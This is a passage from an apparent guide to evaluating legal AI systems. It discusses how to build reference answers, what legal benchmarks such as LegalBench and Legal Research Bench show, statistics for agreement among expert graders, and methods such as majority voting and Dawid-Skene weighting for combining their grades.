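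In 2022 a reform also split the national fire safety code in two, but commercial search engines often still ranked pages with the old code first. Chae and colleagues therefore collected the statutes as they stood on 30 April 2025. An evaluator who copies this design should compare the date of every reply with that date, since a reply from 2021 could correctly apply a code that no longer exists.

### Expert panels on a new regulation

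When a regulation is too new for replies or rulings, an evaluator can ask a panel of experts and adopt their typical view. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) did this for the EU's AI Act in *AIReg-Bench*. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation, each for a fictional AI system with a use that the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring or hiring. Three legal experts from a team of six read each excerpt and scored from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. The median of the three scores became the reference.

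Few specialists in the Act were available, so the team consisted of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers who listed regulation among their specialties. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

A median can also hide a sharp split among experts. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5, so its reference score is 5. A model that answers 1 is four points off, the largest error the scale allows, even though one of the three experts gave the same score.

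The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the panel's median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, so it could evidently predict the panel's middle opinion. A court or market regulator might still disagree with the panel, and for most of the Act nobody could yet check whether one would.

### Who won the case

Yang and colleagues do not treat the winner's brief as the better one in their own study, because the drafter of a brief does not control the law, the facts or the judge. Court records offer thousands of free outcomes, but a grading method that picks the winners may only be detecting which side had the stronger case.

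Suppose an evaluator tests two graders on 100 pairs of opposing briefs by counting how often each picks the side that won. In 70 cases the law so plainly favors one side that it wins whatever the briefs say, and in the other 30 the better brief wins. If each side is equally likely to have the better brief, a grader who always identifies the better brief will pick the winner in about 35 of the 70 one-sided cases and in all 30 close ones, for a score of about 65. A grader who ignores the writing, picks the side the law favors and guesses in the close cases will score about 85, so he would rank above the grader who can judge briefs.

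Case outcomes are also an unreliable way to check a legal answer. If the Ohio office manager sued for overtime and lost because she filed too late, her employer's win would not show that $1,128 was the correct minimum. Before using a decision as a reference, the evaluator has to read the opinion to find out whether the court ruled on the question.

### Rulings that arrive after the question

A ruling issued after a system has answered cannot have influenced the answer, and the graders cannot have looked it up. Later rulings are therefore attractive for contested and undecided questions, which have no reference answer today. The evaluator stores the responses, waits for a court to decide, and counts how many were right.

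The count measures how well a system predicts court rulings. This is useful because clients often want to know what a judge will do, but it differs from giving good advice. Before the Seventh Circuit ruled on marketing texts, a careful lawyer might have told the company to assume that the do-not-call rules covered texts to its Chicago customers, because being wrong could cost up to $500 per message. The court then held that the rules did not cover texts. A grader who used the ruling as the answer key would fail the lawyer's advice and pass a reply that told the company to text freely, even if that reply gave no reasons.

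Chance is another problem. Suppose that on each of the company's 16 contested questions the courts have a 60 percent chance of favoring one side. A perfect forecaster would pick that side every time and get 9.6 right on average, while someone who tossed a coin would get 8. Both scores typically vary by about two either way, so an evaluator cannot reliably tell the two apart from 16 rulings. If a system states probabilities, the evaluator can at least check over many rulings whether the events it rates at 60 percent happen about 60 percent of the time.

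She may also wait for years. Parties settle, courts decide cases on other grounds, and no one may ever litigate the shift-notice statute. If a court rules and its decision contradicts an earlier answer, that still proves little about the answer under either theory of law discussed above. Hart would say that the judge partly made the rule, so there was nothing for the earlier answer to get wrong, and Dworkin would accept that the judge could have been mistaken.

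A ruling is still the right reference for the same question asked after it in the same jurisdiction. For responses written before the ruling, the evaluator should report forecasting accuracy separately from legal quality.

### From fixed labels to open answers

Early legal benchmarks avoided many of these difficulties by using questions with short, fixed answers. CaseHOLD, from 2021, consists of multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick the correct holding of a cited case, which is the rule the case stands for. Other researchers have since tested models on a version with the correct holding removed. LegalBench, by Guha and colleagues, followed in 2023 with 162 tasks, many designed by lawyers, from 36 sources. The tasks cover six kinds of legal reasoning, including spotting issues, recalling rules and interpreting texts. In one task, the model must classify a piece of evidence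 as hearsay or not. LegalBench excludes long documents and tasks with subjective or ambiguous answers.

As models improved, evaluators turned to the work that lawyers sell, such as memos and research answers, which can't be graded by matching them to a label. Yang and colleagues describe a shift to expert assessment, either with rubrics, as in BigLaw Bench from the legal AI company Harvey, or by asking experts which of two answers they prefer. Many of these newer benchmarks come from companies that keep most of the questions private. This limits leaks into training data but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the reference answers.

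On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard with 88.56 percent, and the thirtieth model was only about four points behind. The gaps between these models are far larger when they have to do the research themselves.

| Model | LegalBench, 1 October 2026 | Legal Research Bench, 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% | 49.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.40% | 20.67% |
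| Claude Opus 5 | 86.97% | 55.29% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.74% | 15.87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.46% | 15.38% |

In most *LegalBench* tasks, the model reads a short text and assigns a label. It does not have to find the authority, check that the authority is still in force or notice that another court disagrees, so a score near 90 percent is no evidence that the model can do any of these. On the overtime question, a model could correctly classify the manager's duties and still report the wrong salary.

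Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring. In Drozdov and colleagues' paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 20.8 percent of the questions fully correctly but earned 75.4 percent of the rubric points.

### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench*, published in October 2026, is a careful example of writing reference answers from scratch. Fifteen practicing attorneys, with an average of 15 years of experience, wrote its 413 questions around new sets of facts so that a model could not just recall a known case. They used AI only for light copyediting. A second attorney reviewed each item. Each item lists the authorities that support its reference answer, 6.2 on average, and includes an "as of" date where needed.

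Each rubric criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. Under all-pass scoring, an all-or-nothing rule, a response that meets every criterion still fails if a web address it cites is invalid or leads to something other than the claimed authority. This happened in 4.3 percent of runs.

The paper's best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9 percent of the questions but earned 85.4 percent of the points. All-pass scoring easily produces such a gap. A response with a 90 percent chance of meeting each of nine independent criteria will meet all nine only 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). But the failures were often serious, with about 41 percent of failures across the thirteen models involving a missed three-point criterion. Without research tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7 percent of the questions.

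The models did somewhat better on regulatory questions than they did overall. Together they passed 32.2 percent of the questions in administrative and regulatory law and 31.0 percent of those that required interpreting a regulatory framework, compared with 27.2 percent of all questions. Family law had the lowest pass rate, at 14.9 percent.

The models were most clearly weak on questions that require reconciling several authorities. They passed 20.4 percent of these, compared with 29.9 percent of the other questions. All thirteen models did worse on them, and the gap shrank but remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for area of law and the number of criteria and sources.

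This category includes more than conflicting precedents. The models' pass rate was 25.6 percent on the 25 questions about resolving conflicting precedents, close to the overall rate, but only 21.5 percent on questions comparing jurisdictions and 21.4 percent on questions where several legal regimes interact. The samples are small, so this ranking may be due to chance, but a retailer with shops in several states will ask many questions of the last two kinds.

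Newer models have done better. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Drozdov and colleagues' leaderboard with 55.77 percent, and three models tied for second with 55.29 percent. The leaderboard uses only the 208 questions in the private test set, so the leader passed 116 and the next three passed 115 each, a difference too small to justify choosing one over another. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75 percent on this smaller set, twelve points behind the leader, so nearly all of the thirteen-point rise since the paper comes from better models rather than easier questions.

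Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score in administrative and regulatory law, at 69.7 percent. The leaderboard has reconciliation figures for only 14 models, none of them current leaders, so it is unclear whether the newest models have narrowed that gap.

### Questions that never enter the test

Drozdov and colleagues require that attorneys be able to agree on each answer, so the scores describe only the part of the law on which attorneys agree. All-pass scoring needs this rule because it would be unfair to fail a response for taking a position that another competent attorney would defend.

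Twenty-seven of the questions concern consensus or disagreement across courts. The rule allows these because attorneys can agree that a split exists even if they would take different sides. The models passed only 17.9 percent of these questions. The rule excludes questions that require a lawyer to take a position when her colleagues would take a different one. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that they left out judgment under uncertainty, and suggest that future tests measure when a system admits doubt or defers to a human.

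For the retail company, this could reverse the ranking. Suppose System A, which always gives a definite conclusion, answers 60 of the 72 settled and obscure questions correctly, and System B, which sometimes abstains, answers 54 correctly. A test built on the agreement rule would give A 83 percent and B 75 percent. Suppose also that A gives acceptable answers to only 7 of the 28 contested and undecided questions, because it presents one view as the law, while B gives acceptable answers to 21. Over all 100 questions, A would then score 67 percent and B 75 percent. The evaluator should therefore report how many questions she dropped and why, and grade them separately, accepting more than one answer.

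### A checklist for each reference answer

A reference answer needs a record of what it is based on and when later graders should stop trusting it. The examples below are for the overtime question and the shift-notice question, both asked on 2 March 2026.

| Entry | What to record | Overtime salary in Ohio | "Prompt" notice of a shift change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The day on which the answer must be correct | 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 |
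| Jurisdiction | The law that applies and, if it matters, the court | Federal law, as the question asks | The state that passed the statute |
| Authority | The source for each step, and the check that it is still in force | The $684 rule, and the Texas ruling of 15 November 2024 that set aside the 2024 increases | The wording of the statute, and a log of the searches that found no ruling or guidance |
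| Accepted alternatives | Other answers that should pass | $35,568 a year; a mention of $1,128 as a figure that the court set aside | Any period with proper support, if the answer makes clear that the question is open |
| Reviewer | A second lawyer who knows the field and answered before seeing the first answer | An employment lawyer | An employment lawyer in that state |
| Expiry | The event or date that requires a new check | A new Labor Department rule or court decision, or the next round of grading | The first ruling, agency guidance or amendment, or the next round of grading |

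## Measuring how far expert graders agree

The retail company's three attorneys have 200 answers to grade, two for each of the 100 questions. Before comparing the systems, the evaluator needs to know how much a grade depends on who gave it. If one attorney would pass 70 of System A's answers and another only 55, a five-point gap between the systems could easily come from the choice of attorney.

### Collecting grades that can be compared

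Graders drift towards a grade they have already seen, according to research that Nagl cites, so a second grader who sees the first grade will seem to agree more than she does. The company's attorneys therefore grade separately. Each grader should also get the answers in her own random order. Whoever wrote the reference answer should not count as a grader. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected a grade from each task's author for *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal case solutions, but left it out of the agreement figures because the author knew which solution she had in mind.

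Graders also need practice on material that will not count toward the results. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two experts with doctorates in tax law check an AI system's structured summaries of Italian tax-court judgments. The experts discussed ten judgments together, graded ten more separately, compared results and wrote their final guidelines. Both then graded the same 20 new judgments without seeing each other's work, and each graded 15 more alone. They listed the legal issues in each judgment before looking at the system's list, to avoid being influenced by it.

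The company can copy this partial overlap. At 20 minutes an answer, having all three attorneys grade all 200 answers would take 200 hours of attorney time. If all three grade both answers to 40 randomly chosen questions and divide the other 120 answers among themselves, the total falls to 120 hours. Two graders are enough to calculate agreement, but the evaluator then cannot tell which of them grades unusually.

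### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two attorneys each grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail.

| | Second attorney passes | Second attorney fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attorney passes | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| First attorney fails | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both, here 80 percent. It is easy to understand, but two people who pass most answers will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement, allows for this:

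κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's method calculates Pₑ by assuming that each attorney grades at random but keeps her own overall pass rate. The first attorney passes 82 percent of answers and the second passes 78 percent, so by chance both would pass an answer 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.6396 of the time and both would fail it 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.0396 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 67.9 percent, and kappa is (0.800 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679), or 0.38, which means the attorneys achieved 38 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

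A sample of 100 answers gives only an imprecise estimate of agreement. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62, so the evaluator should not read much into a second round of grading that gives 0.50.

Ordinary kappa weights every disagreement equally, which makes sense for pass or fail but not for a scale from 1 to 5. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

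### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have both graded everything. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more graders and with missing grades, so it suits the company's partial overlap. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades drawn from the whole pool. For pass or fail grades, the disagreement is 0 if the two grades match and 1 if they differ. For numerical grades, it is usually the squared difference. In the example, Dₒ is 0.20. The pool holds 160 passes and 40 fails, and two grades drawn from it differ 32.2 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.322, again 0.38. Alpha treats the graders as interchangeable, whereas kappa uses each grader's own pass rate.

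The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for grades in points. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(graders) + V(error)]

V stands for variance. V(graders) reflects how much graders differ in strictness, and V(error) covers the remaining variation, including a grader's reaction to a particular answer. The formula assumes that a one-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale and that the graders are a random sample of the people who might have graded.

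An ordinary correlation does not show whether one grader is harsher than another. Suppose one German examiner gives three scripts 2, 5 and 8 points and another gives them 5, 8 and 11, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. Their grades correlate perfectly, but the weakest script fails with the first examiner and passes with the second. The ICC for these grades is 0.67, because the constant three-point gap counts as disagreement.

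Averaging several graders makes the result more reliable. If a single grader's ICC is r, the ICC for the mean of k graders is

r(k) = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In 1968 Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl reports that the reliability was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the mean of all 17. The two figures are consistent, because the formula gives 0.96 for the mean of 17 graders when the reliability of one is 0.58. The mean of three such professors would have a reliability of 0.81, and it would take seven to pass 0.90.

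An evaluation that uses one attorney per answer should therefore report the single-grader figure, even if a panel took part in the agreement study. The formula also assumes that graders' errors are independent, which was not true of the three attorneys who all relied on the outdated Code.

| Type of grade | Chance-corrected statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or criterion met or not | Cohen's kappa for two graders, Krippendorff's alpha for more | The full table of counts, and agreement on passes and on fails |
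| A few ordered levels | Quadratic weighted kappa, or alpha for ordered grades | The share of grades that match exactly and the share within one level |
| Points | ICC for a single grader, and for the mean if a panel decides | The average gap in points, and each grader's mean |

When graders make lists, such as the legal issues in a judgment, the evaluator can report how far the lists overlap. In the Italian study, one expert found 47 issues in the 20 shared judgments and the other found 37, all of which the first had also found. The overlap was 88.1 percent on the F1 measure, which is 100 percent for identical lists. Piccioli and colleagues estimated a 95 percent interval of 79 to 98 percent by repeatedly resampling whole judgments, because several issues from one judgment are not independent evidence. The retail company should likewise keep both answers to a question together when it estimates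 an interval.

### High agreement with a kappa below zero

Now suppose the two attorneys grade 100 answers from a stronger system. Both pass 94 of them, each fails three that the other passes, and they never fail the same answer. Agreement has risen to 94 percent. But each attorney passes 97 percent, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2 percent, and kappa is −0.03, meaning the attorneys agree slightly less often than chance would predict.

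Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. When nearly every answer passes, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can reduce kappa to nearly zero. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement on pass-or-fail grades as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. It assumes that graders guess only on the answers they find hard. With p at 0.97, chance agreement falls to 5.8 percent and AC1 is (0.940 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), or 0.94. On the first set of 100 answers, where kappa was 0.38, AC1 is 0.71.

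The AC1 of 0.94 is misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether her attorneys can spot a bad answer, even though AC1 is sometimes presented as the solution to kappa's problem. The attorneys failed three answers each and did not agree on any of them. Calculating agreement separately for each grade is more informative. For fails, the evaluator doubles the number of answers that both attorneys failed and divides by the total number of fails they gave. This is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent, in the first example and 0 out of 6 in the second. Agreement on passes, calculated the same way, is 88 percent in the first and 97 percent in the second.

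The same problem occurs in real data. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyze freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, working separately, read each analysis alongside the Court's own reasoning and recorded whether it contained each of four required steps, such as asking whether the interference was lawful. They disagreed on 11 of 240 steps. Agreement was 97 percent, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more graders, was 0.14.

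Raina and colleagues explain the low kappa as a known artifact, because almost every step was present and chance alone would produce most of the agreement. Their published figures imply that the students marked a step as missing in only 13 of 720 grades, which puts chance agreement at about 96.5 percent. The explanation is correct but limited, and the students were evidently not grading at random.

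The same figures imply that the three students never all agreed that a step was missing. When one student marked a step as missing, another student agreed in only about 15 percent of comparisons (4 of 26). The study therefore offers good evidence that the students recognized steps that were present, but almost no evidence that they could reliably notice a missing one. Testing this would require more analyses with missing steps, which the researchers could create by deleting steps from complete analyses.

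Five-level scales have the same difficulty when most grades are near the top. The two Italian experts rated nine aspects of the system's summaries from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were all above 4.3. Because kappa is unstable on such data, Piccioli and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, the version for ordered scales, which was at least 0.93 for every aspect. On one aspect, whether the system had stated the issue at the right level of generality, the experts gave the same rating only 64.3 percent of the time, although 92.9 percent of their ratings were within one point of each other. Piccioli and colleagues published all three figures, and kappa in an appendix, so readers can see that an AC2 of 0.93 does not mean the grades were nearly identical.

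An evaluator who grades pass or fail should publish the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate the other statistics. In the text she can give the percent agreement, the agreement on fails, and one named chance-corrected coefficient with its interval. If fails are rare and matter most, she should also have the attorneys grade an extra batch with more bad answers and report those results separately.

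### What studies of expert graders have found

German law exams provide some of the clearest evidence of how far grades can vary. Clemens Hufeld (2024) had 23 graders mark 15 beginners' scripts from a mock exam. Each script went to 15 or 16 of the graders, who had a model solution but no scheme that assigned points to its parts. The highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale. Nagl and colleagues report that only 42 percent of grades fell within one point of the script's mean.

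For *BenGER*, three reviewers from a pool of five graded each of 45 case solutions without knowing who had written it. Fifteen solutions came from people working alone, 15 from people using AI and 15 from AI systems. The reviewers had a reference solution and scored ten aspects, including the result, the legal grounds and the structure. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.63 for a single reviewer's score and 0.84 for the mean of three reviewers' scores.

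In three other studies, people graded text written by AI. In LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, three experts compared AI answers with the examining professor's reference answer. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote rubrics for realistic questions in law and finance, and two experts decided whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 simplified passages from Canadian insurance forms, and five law students rated how well each simplified passage preserved the legal meaning.

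| Study | Graders | What they graded | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Hart, 1968 | 17 law professors | Student essays, with no scoring guide | ICC | 0.58 for one grader, 0.96 for the mean |
| Hufeld, 2024 | 15 or 16 per script | 15 exam scripts, with a model solution | Average gap between highest and lowest grade | 6.47 of 18 points |
| *BenGER* | 3 per solution | 45 case solutions, with a reference solution and ten aspects to score | ICC | 0.63 for one grader, 0.84 for the mean |
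| LEXam | 3 legal experts | AI answers to exam questions, with a reference answer | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.49 |
| *PRBench* | 2 experts | Yes-or-no criteria for answers to 101 law and finance tasks | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 |
| *JUDGEBERT* | 5 law students | 297 simplified passages, from 1 to 10 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 |

The numbers in the last column come from different statistics, so they do not show that the *BenGER* reviewers agreed most and the Canadian students least. In the first worked example, the same 100 pairs of grades gave 0.38 or 0.71, depending on the formula.

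The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose graders' errors, including differences in severity, have a standard deviation of three points. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of four points, the ICC is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. If the same people grade more similar answers, with a standard deviation of two points, it falls to 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31. The *BenGER* solutions ranged from students' unaided work to the output of leading AI systems, which helps explain the high coefficient. The Canadian passages that the students graded all came from one model, so they may have varied less in quality.

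The gap between the highest and lowest grade grows with the number of graders, so gaps from panels of different sizes are not directly comparable. Nagl and colleagues found an average gap of 5.2 grade points among their three reviewers, which they describe as within the range that Hufeld documented. If Hufeld's grades roughly follow a bell curve, however, the average gap among three of his graders chosen at random would be only about three points. The *BenGER* reviewers therefore appear to have differed more about a typical answer than Hufeld's graders did, despite their respectable ICC.

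The experts in *PRBench* also answered narrower questions, such as whether a response mentions a particular tax rule, while the law professors had to weigh a whole essay. An evaluator who combines many criteria into one pass-or-fail grade cannot assume that the grade has the same kappa as the criteria. The *PRBench* coefficient also pools law with finance, so it doesn't measure agreement among lawyers alone.

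Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9 percent agreement between experts on whether the rubrics were valid. That figure comes from a different exercise, in which an independent expert read each finished criterion and marked whether she agreed with it. It does not measure whether two experts would give an answer the same grade, and approving a criterion is easier than writing the same one independently.

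Agreement is most fairly compared within a study, where the same people use the same statistic. The Canadian students also sorted each passage into one of 18 legal categories and judged whether the new version was easier to read. Percent agreement was similar, at 60 and 57 percent, but alpha was 0.55 for the categories and 0.18 for readability. Chance explains much more of the agreement when there are four possible ratings and graders use one or two of them most of the time.

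### Five causes of disagreement

A coefficient measures how much graders disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Some disagreements are slips, such as when a tired attorney overlooks a sentence or clicks the wrong box. If each attorney slips on 5 percent of answers, two attorneys who otherwise agree completely will still differ on 9.5 percent (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), nearly half of the 20 splits in the first example. The evaluator can measure how often attorneys slip by having them grade some of the same answers again two weeks later. An attorney who often reverses her own grades needs more time or shorter sessions.

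Other disagreements arise because some graders are stricter than others. In the *JUDGEBERT* study, three of the students gave more perfect scores, and the other two more often gave the lowest score of 1. When two graders differ in severity, one of them usually passes most of the disputed answers. If the first attorney had passed all 20 disputed answers, rather than 12, she would have passed 90 answers and her colleague 70. Kappa would have risen from 0.38 to 0.41 even though the gap in severity had grown, because chance agreement falls when two pass rates move apart. The evaluator should therefore publish each attorney's pass rate next to kappa. Bar examiners address severity by having graders score common scripts together at the start, and by later slipping in scripts with known scores to identify graders whose standards have drifted.

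When two graders give different scores, it can be hard to tell whether one is more severe or knows more. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that some students may have used their expertise to fill in context and case law missing from the isolated passages. A student who does this can reasonably give a different score from one who considers only the passage itself.

Vague criteria also produce disagreement. Nagl reports that in a German mock exam in public law, the gap between graders' marks was 5.25 points in the group without a point scheme and 2.94 in the group with one. In a Thai study of bar-exam essays, the examiners' alpha was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. The Italian experts' lists of 47 and 37 issues probably differ for a similar reason. Every issue on the shorter list was also on the longer one, so the experts seem to have disagreed about what counts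 as a separate issue. A worked example in the guidelines can resolve some of this disagreement.

Missing knowledge is the most dangerous cause of disagreement in a legal evaluation, because the attorney in the minority may be the only one who is right. In March 2026, an employment lawyer who knew about the Texas ruling would have failed the $1,128 answer while two generalists passed it. More precise criteria would not have helped the generalists. To find such cases, the evaluator can circulate the authorities behind the grades without naming the graders and ask everyone to grade again, as she does when labeling questions.

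If the attorneys have the same authorities and clear criteria and still disagree, they may have a real legal dispute. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, offer the best evidence that such disagreement can persist despite careful preparation. They trained four law students for several weeks to label arguments in decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. The students used detailed guidelines with examples and flowcharts, and at least two of them labeled each of 272 decisions.

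Agreement varied widely between types of argument. Alpha was 0.95 in one part of the project and 0.94 in the other for arguments from case law, but only 0.20 and 0.21 for arguments from practical consequences. The same students produced both sets of labels, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference. Rarity does not explain it either, because arguments from legal scholarship were the second rarest type and still reached at least 0.90. The students could see a citation to a case or a commentary on the page, but they had to interpret a passage to decide whether the court was relying on practical consequences.

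Koref and colleagues revised their definitions and added examples, but agreement in the three weakest categories improved only modestly. They report that most disagreements involved good reasons for either label and that clear mistakes were rare. They conclude that the disagreements arose mainly from the legal concepts, which remain imprecise when applied to real decisions.

The students also judged whether each decision as a whole was formalistic, meaning that the court kept closely to the wording of the rules. A formalistic judge would dismiss an appeal filed one day late even if the lawyer had been in the hospital. Kappa for this judgment was 0.65, which is "substantial agreement" on one common scale. Krippendorff's stricter guideline, which he wrote for alpha, requires 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for even tentative ones. An evaluator who applied it mechanically would throw out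 many of the contested questions she wanted to test.

### When experts agree on the wrong answer

A shared bias can raise an agreement coefficient. Nagl cites studies in which law answers got higher grades when they were longer and used more legal jargon. If all 17 professors in 1968 had preferred long essays, their reliability would have been higher, because the ICC formula would have counted the extra points they all gave for length as real differences between the essays.

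Measuring how often experts are right requires testing them on questions with known answers. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, did this with paid tax preparers in *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014). Its investigators posed as taxpayers and visited 19 randomly selected offices in one metropolitan area with prepared sets of facts. Only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. Twelve failed to report income that did not appear on a wage statement, such as cash tips.

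The preparers' errors were clustered. Suppose the other seven handled the extra income correctly, and an evaluator picked three of the 19 at random to vote on whether it belonged on the return. The majority would have been wrong about 70 percent of the time. Unanimous panels would have been even less reliable, with about six wrong for every one that was right.

The GAO warned that its small sample could not represent all preparers. Preparers may also leave out cash income because customers like large refunds, not because they don't know the rules. And preparing a return is a different task from grading someone else's answer. But the law on tips was settled, and most of the professionals still made the same mistake. The retail company should therefore include some answers with known errors among those its attorneys grade, and report how many of these the attorneys catch as well as how often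 they agree.

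## Recording and using disagreement among experts

Suppose the retail company's three attorneys grade an answer separately, and two pass it while the third fails it. The evaluator can take the majority's grade, ask a senior lawyer to decide, have the attorneys discuss the answer until they agree, give more weight to the attorneys who seem most accurate, keep all three grades, or treat both grades as reasonable. Whichever she chooses, she should store each attorney's original grade and reasons, because she cannot work out who gave which grade from the majority result alone.

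### When a majority vote helps

A majority vote costs nothing beyond the grades themselves, and it corrects slips, since two tired attorneys rarely overlook the same sentence. If three graders work independently and each is right with probability p, the majority label is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p³ is the chance that all three are right and 3p²(1 − p) is the chance that exactly two are. For graders who are each right 80 percent of the time, this gives 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6 percent. On an obscure question, each might be right only 40 percent of the time. The majority is then right 35.2 percent of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than any one of them alone. Adding graders makes a good panel better and a bad one worse. With five, the figures are 94.2 and 31.7 percent.

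An overall average can hide the accuracy that majority voting loses on obscure questions. Suppose each attorney grades one answer to each of the company's 50 settled questions with 80 percent accuracy and one to each of the 22 obscure questions with 40 percent accuracy. A single attorney would grade about 48.8 of the 72 answers correctly, and the majority about 52.5. But on the obscure questions, the majority would grade about 7.7 answers correctly, compared with 8.8 for a single attorney.

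The formula also assumes that the attorneys make mistakes independently. Lawyers who took the same courses and use the same practice guides will often be wrong together. Suppose all three attorneys rely on one source for half the answers, that source is right 80 percent of the time, and they work independently on the rest. Each attorney is still right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is now right only 84.8 percent of the time. The reliability of unanimous grades falls further. They are wrong about once in 65 cases when the attorneys are fully independent, and about once in seven with the shared source. A third attorney with different training and a different research database is therefore more useful than several who resemble the first two.

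### Adjudication and discussion

A senior adjudicator makes sense when the question has a right answer that someone who knows the field better can find. Nagl reports that the new US bar exam, NextGen, uses independent double grading with adjudication for its written answers.

Suppose two attorneys grade each answer, and a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time decides when they disagree. On settled questions, where each attorney is right 80 percent of the time, they disagree on 32 percent of answers and the final grades are right 92.8 percent of the time. This is more accurate than a majority vote of three such attorneys and takes fewer readings. On obscure questions, where each attorney is right 40 percent of the time, the final grades are right only 59.2 percent of the time. Both attorneys are wrong on 36 percent of these answers, and the specialist never sees them because the attorneys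 agree. The specialist should therefore grade every answer to an obscure question. On settled questions, she should also grade a random sample of the answers that the attorneys agree on.

Discussion is most useful when one grader knows something the others do not. If an attorney who has found the controlling ruling can always convince her colleagues by showing it to them, the group is right whenever at least one member is. Three attorneys who are each right 40 percent of the time would then reach the right grade 78.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³), compared with 35.2 percent by majority vote. The 78.4 percent figure is an upper limit, since a senior or confident colleague may talk someone out of a correct grade.

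The evaluator should still calculate agreement from the grades the attorneys gave before any discussion. Exam boards have other priorities. According to Nagl, for example, German federal constitutional law allows a second examiner to see the first examiner's grade.

Neither adjudication nor discussion until consensus suits a question on which lawyers really disagree. An adjudicator would replace the disagreement with her own opinion, and a group that talks until it agrees may record only the view of its most persistent member.

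### Weighting graders by estimated accuracy

A vote counts every attorney equally, even if one of them is much better at spotting bad answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting graders without an answer key. Their example came from medicine, where several anesthetists had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the patients' true condition. The method estimates the true grades and each grader's error rates together. For pass or fail grades, it works like this:

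1. Start with a guess at the true grades, usually the majority label.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and calculate the share of good answers, how often each grader passes a good answer, and how often she passes a bad one.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Put these probabilities in place of the first guess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

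Suppose the estimates settle at 70 percent good answers. All three attorneys pass 90 percent of good answers, but two of them also pass 60 percent of bad ones, while the third passes only 10 percent of bad ones. The two lenient attorneys now pass an answer that the strict one fails. If the answer is good, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, and if it is bad, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9. Multiplying by the shares of good and bad answers gives

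good: 0.7 × 0.081 = 0.0567
bad: 0.3 × 0.324 = 0.0972

so the probability that the answer is good is 0.0567 / (0.0567 + 0.0972), or 37 percent. The strict attorney's one vote outweighs the other two.

Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the graders' errors are independent given the true grade. When graders share errors, the method can misjudge which expert is right. Suppose two generalists and an employment lawyer grade 100 answers to questions like the Ohio overtime one. All three pass 50 good answers and fail 20 bad ones. The other 30 state superseded law. The employment lawyer fails them, but both generalists pass them because they use the same outdated page.

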